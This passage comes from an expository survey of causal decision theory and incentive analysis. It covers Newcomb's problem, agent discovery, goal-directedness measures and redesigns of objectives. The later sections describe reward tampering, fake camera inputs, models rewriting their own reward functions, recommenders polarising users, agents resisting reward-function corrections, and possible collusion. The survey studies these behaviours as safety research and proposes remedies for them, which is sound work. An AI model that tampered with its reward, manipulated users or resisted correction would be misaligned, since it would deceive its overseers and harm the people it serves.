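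A less exotic problem arises when the agent is unsure of the causal model. Hitchcock sets it aside by assuming that the agent is certain of a single model. Schwarz, building on earlier work by Stern, imagines a smoker with two equally likely hypotheses. On the first, the chance of intervening to smoke is 0.9 and so is the chance of cancer. On the second, both chances are 0.1. Smoking has no effect on cancer under either hypothesis, and the two are independent. But an intervention to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis, so

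P(cancer | intervenes to smoke) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The corresponding figure for not smoking is 0.18. A smoker who conditioned on the intervention would quit smoking because of a correlation that is not causal.

Stern's earlier remedy was to keep the probabilities of the causal models K as they were before the act:

EU(d) = Σ P(K) · E(U | do(d), K), summed over K

Both options then carry a 0.5 risk of cancer. Schwarz points out that this makes the intervention redundant in Newcomb's problem, because if "the box is full" and "the box is empty" count as two causal models, taking both boxes is $1,000 better in each, even if one conditions on the ordinary act. The result is essentially the causal decision theory that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed in the early 1980s.

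This defeats the attempt to recast causal decision theory (CDT) as evidential decision theory (EDT) that conditions on a different event. Pearl's do-operator avoids this problem if the graph includes the uncertain hypothesis as a variable. The hypothesis is then a common cause of smoking and cancer, and do(smoke) deletes the arrow from the hypothesis to smoking.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to repair Glymour and Meek's idea by requiring that every option have the same chance just before a genuine choice. Both hypotheses would then give smoking a chance of 0.5, so smoking would not favour either one. This is a very demanding idea of choice, since upbringing and personality seem to incline people one way or another, and Stern leaves open whether to accept it.

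### Can a causal theorist take one box?

Spohn had defended taking both boxes since 1976, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he argues that CDT recommends taking one box if the graph distinguishes the decision (B*) from the act of taking one box or both (B). The decision is a state of mind, a complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. It causes both the act (B* → B) and the prediction (B* → P). An agent that settles B* should therefore decide to take one box, because that decision causes the predictor to fill it.

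A modeller who leaves out B* has to draw an arrow from B to P to account for the correlation. Spohn stresses that this arrow only reflects the common cause and doesn't mean that the act influences the past.

Spohn supports the idea with three stories about smoking. If smoking causes cancer, one shouldn't smoke. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, a person with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer by some separate route, a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem resembles the third story.

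The philosopher Ellery Eells drew a different graph, in which some earlier factor X causes both the decision and the prediction: X → B* → B and X → P. The agent is aware of B*, so it learns nothing more about X from its act, and taking both boxes is better. The dispute is therefore about whether the prediction depends on the decision or on something before it.

The timing in the usual story supports Eells, because the agent hears about the boxes only after the predictor has acted, and a decision made then can't cause the prediction. Spohn answers that a rational agent was committed to taking one box all along, much as people believed there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked them. He concedes this may be the weak part of his account.

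Spohn's argument works better for the toxin puzzle. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness, and the reward doesn't depend on drinking it. The agent has time to decide before midnight, and the decision causes the reward. By noon, though, the agent has nothing to gain by drinking. Spohn therefore counts someone as decided only if they refuse to reconsider. Ordinary causal theorists can agree that an agent capable of binding itself should do so in time, but they would deny that an agent still deliberating in front of the boxes in Newcomb's problem has this option.

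### Many time steps

Everitt, Leike and Hutter extend the theories to an agent that alternates between actions and observations. A hidden state s, such as a parasite or the contents of a box, can influence both. The theories differ in what the agent treats as evidence about s when it predicts its next observation:

- **Action-evidential:** the history and the next action.
- **Policy-evidential:** the history, the next action and everything the agent plans to do later.
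- **Causal:** the history only.

Even the causal agent learns about s from its past actions, because s may have influenced them. A self-deluded model makes the mistake of learning this way when the hidden variable had no influence on its actions. There is only one causal version, because interventions on later actions give no evidence about s and can't affect an earlier observation.

The causal agent will pay to commit itself to taking one box. Suppose that before the prediction it can spend $300,000 on a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. With the contract, taking one box is better by $1,000, so the predictor fills the opaque box and the agent gets $700,000. Without it, the causal agent expects $501,000 if it initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. Both evidential agents refuse the contract, since they expect $990,000 without it.

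The two evidential versions come apart if the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing, after the predictor has filled it or left it empty:

| Plan | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
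| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Looking is not evidence of how many boxes the agent will take, so the action-evidential agent expects to see the million with probability 0.5. Once it has looked, its choice gives it no new evidence about the million. The policy-evidential agent takes its planned choice into account before looking, so if it plans to take one box, it expects to see the million with probability 0.99.

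However, neither agent looks. Everitt, Leike and Hutter allow only plans that the agent will still want to follow at each later step, and after looking, both agents would take both boxes. The action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid the information, and the policy-evidential agent would pay up to $979,000. The same requirement prevents a policy-evidential agent from making rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains, because the agent would not want to carry out the plan once it rained.

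Everitt, Leike and Hutter make the two versions act differently by letting the agent pay a doctor to remove the parasite before the agent might meet a kitten. The action-evidential agent pays, but the policy-evidential agent doesn't, because it takes its plan to leave the kitten alone as evidence of health. This result depends on a quirk of the model: an agent that meets no kitten must still take a meaningless second action, which half of the time counts as a departure from the plan. Without the quirk, skipping the doctor has a policy-evidential value of −5.1 instead of −3.5. The doctor costs 4, so both agents would pay.

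A simpler version does separate them. Suppose seeing the doctor lowers an agent's utility by 6, infected agents who skip the doctor fall ill tonight and lose 10, and everyone meets a kitten tomorrow. By then, each agent has either fallen ill or not, so petting the kitten adds 1 and every agent plans to do it.

| Option | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −6 + 1 = −5 | −6 + 1 = −5 |
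| Skip the doctor | 0.5 × (−10) + 1 = −4 | 0.8 × (−10) + 1 = −7 |

The policy-evidential agent sees the doctor because it already knows that it will pet the kitten tomorrow, and 80% of those who do are infected. The action-evidential agent ignores that evidence until tomorrow and skips the doctor. If an agent's own choices count as evidence at all, it is hard to see why a choice it is sure to make should count only when it is the next choice.

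The causal agent has a different difficulty, because its choices depend on what the modeller includes in the hidden state s. Everitt, Leike and Hutter show that one can move all the uncertainty out of s and into chance events that follow the actions, without changing the probability of any action or observation. The evidential agents' values stay the same, but the causal agent now behaves exactly like the action-evidential one. In Newcomb's problem, this means leaving out the prediction and letting the action directly determine the chance of a million. The two models fit the same records, and Everitt, Leike and Hutter know of no general principle for choosing between them.

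One could instead ask which causal model the agent itself uses. *Subjective Causality* (2024) proves that if an agent's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility in some causal model. A further axiom makes that model unique. The theorem covers only single-step decisions. It also assumes that the agent's options are interventions, so it can't settle whether a predicted choice is an intervention.

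## How can we tell which variables are decisions?

Every diagram so far had its decisions and utilities already marked. These are obvious for a mouse looking for cheese, but less obvious for a machine-learning system, which can consist of several programs trained on different objectives. Marking the wrong variables leads to wrong conclusions about incentives. Kenton and colleagues propose identifying decisions and utilities by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

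This separates agents from things that are useful by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

### Finding the arrows

The procedure uses the mechanised graph, in which each variable has a mechanism node. In the mouse example, the variables are the mouse's direction D, its position X and whether it gets the cheese, U. The rule for U includes the cheese's location. We don't yet know which variable is a decision, so we label all three mechanisms the same way, as Θ_D, Θ_X and Θ_U.

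To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter fixes all the others, including the mechanisms, then varies the first and checks whether the second responds. If it responds under at least one setting of the others, there is an arrow. The experimenter repeats this for every pair, in both directions.

With the original numbers, the mouse always goes right. If the experimenter makes the floor so slippery that its chance of keeping its footing falls from 0.75 to 0.25, going right succeeds with probability

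0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

and going left with probability 0.70. The mouse switches to going left, so there is an arrow Θ_X → Θ_D. Moving the cheese to the left most of the time also makes the mouse switch, which gives Θ_U → Θ_D. Changing the mouse's rule has no effect on the ice or on where the cheese goes, so no arrows run the other way.

These changes have to be pre-policy interventions, so the experimenter keeps each one in place until the mouse's behaviour settles.

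### Ends and means

The two arrows into Θ_D show that the mouse adapts, but not what it is trying to achieve. To find out, Kenton and colleagues look for terminal arrows. An arrow Θ_W → Θ_V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- Θ_V still responds to Θ_W when W no longer affects its children.
- Θ_V stops responding to Θ_W when V no longer affects its children.

To test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, the experimenter lets a coin flip decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. The mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so Θ_X → Θ_D is not terminal. This means the mouse valued its position only as a means to the cheese.

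Getting the cheese has no children in the graph, so there are no outgoing edges to cut, and the mouse still adapts to Θ_U. The experimenter then makes the mouse land on a random side whichever way it sets off. Its direction no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so it stops adapting to where the cheese usually is. Θ_U → Θ_D therefore meets both conditions.

The condition on V excludes responses that serve no purpose. Suppose that adjusting the cheese dispenser shakes the floor and cracks the ice. The ice then responds to Θ_U, but it would crack even if the mouse's position affected nothing. The arrow Θ_U → Θ_X is therefore not terminal, so the procedure does not classify the ice as an agent.

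The last step is to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow starts there. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, this correctly makes D the decision, U the utility and X a chance variable.

Kenton and colleagues also give a reverse algorithm, which uses s-reachability to draw a mechanised graph from an influence diagram. Converting between the two can lose information. For example, an influence diagram cannot record that the dispenser cracks the ice. They warn that the graphical tests for incentives are reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism.

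### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Each agent's decisions can affect its own utilities, and agents do not share utilities | Two agents look like one, or a decision looks like a chance variable |
| Agents play optimally in every situation, after every change | An agent that fails to adapt looks like a chance variable |
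| Agents always break ties between equally good rules in the same way | A mouse with nothing at stake changes direction when the ice changes, so its position looks like an end |
| Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows | A caretaker adjusts the ice to help the mouse, so the mouse's position looks like a decision |
| Experimenters can make each variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way | They can vary the cheese's chance of being on the right only between 0.6 and 0.9, so the mouse always goes right and seems not to adapt |

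Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive. It excludes assistance games, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe, and both receive the same utility. The procedure assigns all the decisions in such a game to a single agent.

The procedure also excludes agents that affect their own utility only through their reputation. Suppose a café decides how much care to take over a meal after the customer has paid. The care affects only the customer's enjoyment. Customers know how careful the café usually is, so its decision rule affects its income, but its care on a particular day does not. The procedure would label both the café's care and its income as chance variables.

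### Thermostats and trained policies

Suppose someone replaces a heater with a device that cools the room when on. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the replacement, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

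Kenton and colleagues likewise argue that a reinforcement learning policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but that the training process that produced it is. So to decide whether a system is an agent, we have to say whether the system includes the process that made it.

Language models complicate this division. GPT-4 changed its advice when a user said an ambulance was coming, although its weights stayed the same. We can count the user's message as an observation, in which case GPT-4 followed a fixed policy, or as information about how the world works, in which case it adapted its policy, much as a person does when told that circumstances have changed.

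### The actor–critic puzzle

In Kenton and colleagues' one-step version of an actor-critic system, the critic produces a list of scores Q, with one score for each possible action. The actor's action A affects the state S, which affects the reward R. The actor and the critic have different utilities:

- **Actor:** Y = Q(A), the score of the action it chose.
- **Critic:** W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the score matches the reward.

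Neither maximises reward, yet the system as a whole seems to.

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether influence diagrams could handle this case. One could reasonably draw the critic as the only agent and treat the actor as part of its environment. The path from the critic's decision to its utility is then Q → Y → W, which contains neither the state nor the reward. The diagram therefore shows no instrumental control incentive on either, although the system is clearly trying to influence both.

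The discovery procedure shows what is wrong with this diagram. Suppose action 1 leads to a rewarded state with probability 0.8 and action 0 with probability 0.2. An accurate critic gives them scores of 0.8 and 0.2, so the actor chooses action 1. If the experimenter then swaps the effects of the two actions but holds the critic's scores fixed, the actor still chooses action 1. If the critic can adapt, it swaps the scores. The critic's rule therefore responds to how actions affect the state, and the actor's rule responds only to the critic's. Both A and Q are decisions, and they belong to different agents.

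This corrects the diagram but doesn't solve the puzzle, because even in the two-agent diagram, neither agent's path to its own utility passes through the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we need a concept of incentives for several agents acting jointly. They also draw a simpler diagram, A → S → R, with one agent whose utility is the reward. It has the expected incentives, but they don't explain when a modeller may use it in place of the detailed one.

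*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) answers this question using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully represents a detailed one. The modeller specifies how to translate values and interventions from the detailed model to the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention that has a translation, both models give the same probabilities for the translated variables.

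Let s_a be the probability that action a leads to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. An accurate critic gives action a the score

q_a = (1 − s_a) · r₀ + s_a · r₁

This is the expected reward of action a. An actor that picks the highest score therefore makes the same choice as a single agent that maximises expected reward, whatever the values of s and r. The simpler diagram is a valid abstraction, and its incentives on the state and the reward describe the whole system.

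The argument holds only if the critic is accurate about every action, including those the actor never takes. The critic's utility doesn't guarantee this, since it penalises errors only on the chosen action. The single-agent diagram also can't represent an intervention on the critic. For example, if someone froze the critic's scores and then changed the rewards, the system would stop pursuing reward.

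### When is a group a single agent?

Two agents that share a utility do not necessarily act as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose 0 or 1. Each player gets 2 if both choose 1, gets 1 if both choose 0, and gets nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always set both to 1. But two separate players can get stuck both choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. They would act as one agent if each chose assuming that the other would adapt to its choice.

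Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out collective agency in some cases. If all the mechanisms inside a group stay the same whatever happens to other mechanisms, and the simple model preserves everything the group observes, then the group is at most a trivial agent. The result cannot rule out trivial agency, because anything can be said to optimise a utility that never changes. The researchers suggest that such results could help check that AI systems meant to argue against each other are not colluding.

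To find out how far voting turns citizens into a collective agent, they simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its level of pollution, q. A citizen's utility is

a · q − b · q² − d · Q²

where Q is the world's total pollution and a, b and d vary between citizens. The researchers lowered a for many citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium among all of them. They then trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in a utility function of the same form for each country. If the countries behave like agents with these utility functions, the simpler model should predict how much each one pollutes.

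The table shows the error summed over the five countries, averaged over 500 new sets of changes. The baseline assumes pollution stays as it was before the citizens' preferences changed.

| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

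The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method uses payments to make honest voting optimal, then picks the level that maximises the citizens' total utility. That total has the same form as a country's assumed utility, so a perfect translation was certain to exist. The median vote is more informative because it wasn't guaranteed to fit. With a random dictator, the outcome depends on which citizen is drawn, so a model that predicts a single level for each country can't do well. All three results concern one kind of change to citizens' preferences, and a country that looks like an agent under that kind of change might not under others.

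### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes or no answer of Kenton and colleagues' procedure with a number. The paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour.

A goal alone doesn't determine behaviour, because an agent may pursue it well or badly. For each expected utility that is achievable, MacDermott and colleagues therefore find the most random policy that achieves it. They take whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual behaviour, and compare its predictions with random guessing. The result is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG):

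MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π′(d | o) − log(1/n) ) ], summed over decisions

Here π is the system's actual policy, n is the number of options at each decision, and the maximum is over the predicting policies π′. With a single decision, these policies choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β measures competence.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, there is no ice, and it heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is that it does so with probability 0.8. Using natural logarithms, this gives

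MEG = 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the utility. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, as does any system that can't affect the utility in question.

Unlike the discovery procedure, MEG can't always distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if some variables d-separate a system's decisions from its goal, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the goal. If the mouse on the icy floor can't see where the cheese is, its position d-separates its direction from getting the cheese. A mouse that always goes right therefore scores at least as high for its position as for the cheese. Showing that it wants the position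 only for the cheese requires an experiment that separates the position from the cheese.

If the utility is unknown, MEG takes the highest score over a set of candidate utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with a cliff and a goal region of one to four squares. For regions of one, two, three and four squares, an optimal policy's MEG with respect to its true reward was 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. Scores were lower for the larger regions because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. With an unknown utility, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, which looked like pursuing a narrower goal.

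A low score can also come from a lack of ability. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a later method by Everitt and others that addresses this. It first uses controlled tasks to estimate a system's capabilities, then compares its behaviour with the best it could do given those capabilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the method was applied to language models, goal-directedness was measurably distinct from performance.

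### Does the answer depend on the modeller?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables are in the model. In their example, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out correctness instead. They consider all three descriptions reasonable, since someone chose the blueprint to get a working thermometer, and the thermometer to get correct readings.

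MEG has a similar problem. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The mouse would behave the same way under each of these goals until someone offered it different food. An experimenter could make that offer, but would first have to think of the alternative.

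A more basic difficulty is deciding which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the procedure finds an agent when the modeller labels the cheese's location and the mouse's response as mechanisms, but finds none when the same causal structure has only ordinary variables. Commenting on Kenton and colleagues' summary on the AI Alignment Forum, Ryan Carey similarly asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubts that such questions have objective answers.

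Everitt replies that repeated interaction provides a natural way to separate mechanisms from other variables. Suppose a gambler plays a slot machine twice. The machine's odds affect the first payout, which affects how the gambler plays the second time. If we leave the first round's events out of the graph, an arrow runs directly from the odds to the gambler's later policy. The odds and the policy are mechanisms because they carry over between rounds. The reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so its agency comes from evolution, as a thermostat's comes from its designers. Everitt hopes to define "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or evolving again.

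Another commenter asked how much work the experiments take. Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, and suggested merging variables if this is too slow. But his estimate is based only on the number of pairs of variables. To rule out an arrow, the algorithm as written must also try every combination of values for the other variables, and each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. For a trained system, each new setting of a mechanism could also require a new training run. Kenton and colleagues note that faster discovery algorithms exist under further assumptions. Everitt answered that the value of the work is mainly conceptual, and that it matters little whether practical algorithms exist.

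Requiring the agent to play optimally is less of a problem when the experimenter can make large changes. A mouse that ignores small differences will still change direction if the cheese moves from nearly always on the right to nearly always on the left. Jørgensen and colleagues also allow other standards of rationality, such as accepting any policy close enough to the best one. Agents that respond to things for no good reason are harder cases.

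Arghal and colleagues found an example when they had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The model may have been distracted by an object that usually matters in such puzzles. But a literal reading of the test would suggest that it treated the key as a goal in itself, because removing the door is much like cutting a variable off from its children.

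We can't tell from behaviour alone which explanation is right, so Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activations. They recovered a rough map of where the model represented itself and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Some moves that look aimless on the real grid may therefore be sensible attempts to reach the goal from the model's represented position.

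## How can an objective be changed to remove incentives to tamper or manipulate?

The content recommender that Everitt and colleagues describe can get clicks either by suiting the user's opinions or by changing them. Suppose that neutral posts leave the user's opinions alone and get a click rate of 0.5. Polarising posts get only 0.4 at first, but they gradually shift the user's opinions, which raises the rate to 0.7. A recommender that maximises clicks therefore chooses polarising posts. If the user's opinions stayed as they would be after neutral posts, polarising posts would get 0.4, and the recommender would do better with neutral ones.

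The designers could add a reward for healthy opinions, but they would have to decide which opinions are healthy. They can avoid that decision by changing the objective so that shifting opinions does not increase the recommender's reward.

### Predicting the original user's clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose that the recommender maximise predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the original user, which estimates how often that user would click on each post. Posts still affect the user's opinions, but these opinions no longer affect the recommender's utility, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on them. It still has an incentive to control the predicted clicks, which gives it a reason to find posts that the user would like.

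In the example, the model should predict 0.5 for neutral posts and 0.4 for polarising ones. But if a share s of its data on polarising posts comes from users whose opinions have already shifted, it will predict 0.4 + 0.3s. Once s exceeds one third, the recommender chooses polarising posts again. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user had not seen the earlier posts.

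Retraining the model on users whom the recommender has already influenced would also restore the path from posts through opinions to the reward. But if the designers never retrain the model, it will miss changes in taste that the recommender did not cause.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this redesign. The designers choose a set of variables Z that the agent should not use as a means to its goal, and a default action ā. The agent then maximises

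E(U_{a, Z_ā})

This is the expected utility of action a if Z took the value it would have had after the default action. The agent gets credit for every effect of its action except those that pass through Z. With neutral posts as the default and opinions as Z, neutral posts score 0.5 and polarising posts score 0.4. These scores depend on the default. Polarising posts would score 0.7 if they were the default, because their expected utility would be calculated with opinions already shifted.

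The objective does not penalise the agent for changing Z or require it to keep Z constant. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but someone is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path.

Now let Z be the person's position, with every plan scored as if that position won't change. Barging no longer helps, so the agent takes the long path. But if it accidentally knocks the person into the river, it takes the short path from then on because that path is clear, and the objective gives it no reason to help the person out.

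#### Which variables are delicate?

A penalty for barging would also have worked here. Path-specific objectives are meant for what Farquhar and colleagues call delicate state. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm.

Political opinions qualify because there may be no acceptable way to rank them. A share price can qualify because the law may treat deliberate influence on it as market manipulation. The program that calculates an agent's reward qualifies because, even if designers write a penalty for altering it, the altered program may not apply that penalty.

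#### What the designers need to know

For the recommender, the score of a post a is

E(U_{a, O_ā}) = Σ P(o | do(ā)) · E(U | do(a), do(o)), summed over opinions o

Experiments can supply both factors if the designers can observe users' opinions, which is difficult in itself. They also need a correct causal graph.

Experiments are generally not enough when there are several steps. Suppose posts affect how long the user stays on the site, which affects both clicks and opinions. Scoring polarising posts then requires the clicks that would result from the visit length under polarising posts and the opinions that would result from the visit length under neutral posts, but no real visit can have both lengths. A simulator can compute this score because it can rerun the visit with the same noise but different posts.

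Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the delicate variables in practice:

| Baseline | Value of the delicate variables | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | what they would become under a trusted policy | a good simulation of the whole system |
| State | what a rule for their usual development predicts | knowledge of how they normally change |
| Fixed | their current value | a record of that value, and little natural change |

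All three remove the incentive, as long as the agent's action does not affect the baseline, even indirectly. Everitt and colleagues' model of the original user amounts to a fixed baseline.

### Harm without an incentive

A recommender with no incentive to shift opinions may still shift them. If polarising posts got a click rate of 0.6 from users with unchanged opinions, the recommender would choose those posts under either redesign, and users' opinions would shift as a side effect.

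Farquhar and colleagues therefore add that, for safety, the delicate variables must be stable, meaning that actions with some other purpose are unlikely to harm them. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who knows where to press but withstands fumbling and even being used as a mallet. They regard proving that a system is stable as an open problem.

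Farquhar and colleagues simulated recommenders in a setting without stability, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever they see. At regular intervals, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst. This selection favours recommenders that make users' tastes more predictable, so the researchers recalculated the selection scores using each of the three baselines for users' preferences.

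Over 100 runs, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, but none stopped it. They reduced accuracy only slightly and added less than 15% to the training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often.

### Two ways to tamper with a reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies the same kind of analysis to the process that produces an agent's reward. An agent can change the reward function or feed it false information.

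To draw the first diagram, let Sₜ be the state of the world at step t, RFₜ the reward function then in use, and Rₜ the reward. The agent's action A₁ can raise the next reward by two routes:

- **Doing the task:** A₁ → S₂ → R₂
- **Tampering with the reward function:** A₁ → RF₂ → R₂

In the diagram for false inputs, the reward function sees only an observation Oₜ of the world. Let Lₜ be the relationship between the world and that observation, which changes if, for example, someone tapes a picture over the camera. The routes are now:

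- **Doing the task:** A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂
- **Tampering with the input:** A₁ → L₂ → O₂ → R₂

The graphs allow an instrumental control incentive on RF₂ and L₂, and there is some experimental evidence that language models will tamper with their rewards. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In less than 1% of cases, the models then rewrote their own reward functions, which no training task had taught them to do. Neither retraining them not to game tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. According to the review, such a sequence of tasks may not arise naturally.

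### Judging the future by the current reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues compare remedies in a small grid world where the designers want only diamonds in the goal area. The initial reward function has the signs reversed, giving +1 per step for each rock there and −1 for each diamond. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects both values. The agent can also flip the values itself by stepping on two other squares. With one diamond and two rocks, an ordinary agent sets both values to +1, moves all three objects to the goal area and collects 3 per step.

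One remedy is for the agent to judge the whole future by the reward function it has now. At step k, it maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; RFₖ), summed over future steps t

instead of Σ R(Sₜ; RFₜ). Everitt, Hutter and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent's action at step k comes too late to affect RFₖ, and later reward functions no longer determine the rewards it is maximising. This removes the path A₁ → RF₂ → R₂.

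A longer path remains, because the next reward function determines what the agent will try to do next:

A₁ → RF₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

Here R₃ is the reward at step 3 according to RF₁. If the user corrects the reward function after the first step, the agent will start removing rocks from the goal area, which is bad according to RF₁. Since A₁ and A₂ can serve different goals, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues draw them as decisions of two different agents.

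#### Considering or ignoring later changes

An agent that considers later changes to its reward function predicts this conflict and tries to prevent it by preserving the current one. An agent that ignores later changes plans as if it will always follow its current reward function, even though it will follow whichever one is in force at each step. Its planning diagram has no arrow from RF₂ to A₂, so the longer path disappears too.

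| Agent | Behaviour | Diamonds minus rocks in the goal area |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | sets both values to +1 and collects everything | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Uses current function, considers later changes | avoids the user and collects the rocks | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Uses current function, ignores later changes | crosses the user's square, accepts the correction and collects the diamond | 1 − 0 = 1 |

By the designers' standard, the agent that preserves its reward function does even worse than the one that tampers. But its caution would be useful if the reward function were already correct and the danger came from accidents or outsiders. The agent that ignores later changes won't protect the function from them. (The same distinction matters for agents that a user may override or shut down.)

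An agent that ignores future changes to its goal can also waste effort. It might spend many steps moving rocks into the goal area and then have to move them all out again, even if it could have predicted the correction. And because it plans as if its goal will never change, developers may have fewer ways to train it.

The result that such an agent has no incentive to influence its reward function depends on two assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the rewards it assigns must depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in use. The first assumption fails if others can inspect the reward function, and the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

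For an agent that considers later changes, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter the reward function just to learn from the user's reaction.

### Learning a reward function without steering it

An agent that merely accepts corrections has no reason to seek them out. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also describe agents that try to learn what the user wants but can't influence the answer.

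In **direct learning**, the agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden variable that its actions can't affect, and the user's feedback as evidence about that function. In the grid, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible. Under assumptions like those above, its only incentive to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This is usually desirable, but the agent could also get more information by interrogating the user forcefully.

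Direct learning also requires the designers to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants. The agent can't learn this relationship from data, because it never observes the intended reward function or the rewards that function would give. If the designers get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

With a **counterfactual reward**, the agent maximises the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this is a path-specific objective with a policy baseline, in which the reward function is the delicate variable. Designers no longer have to specify how feedback relates to the user's wishes, as long as the agent can learn how the user updates the reward function. But the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not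 have made it under the safe policy.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest combining such learning with an agent that ignores later changes to the learning process itself. The user can then switch off the learning if it goes wrong and set the reward function by hand, and the agent has no incentive to prevent this.

### When the reward function sees a false picture

None of this prevents an agent from feeding false observations to an intact reward function. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function receive observations of only four squares at a time. The agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens, and the reward function counts them as real. An ordinary agent fills its view with fake diamonds and goes to the goal area.

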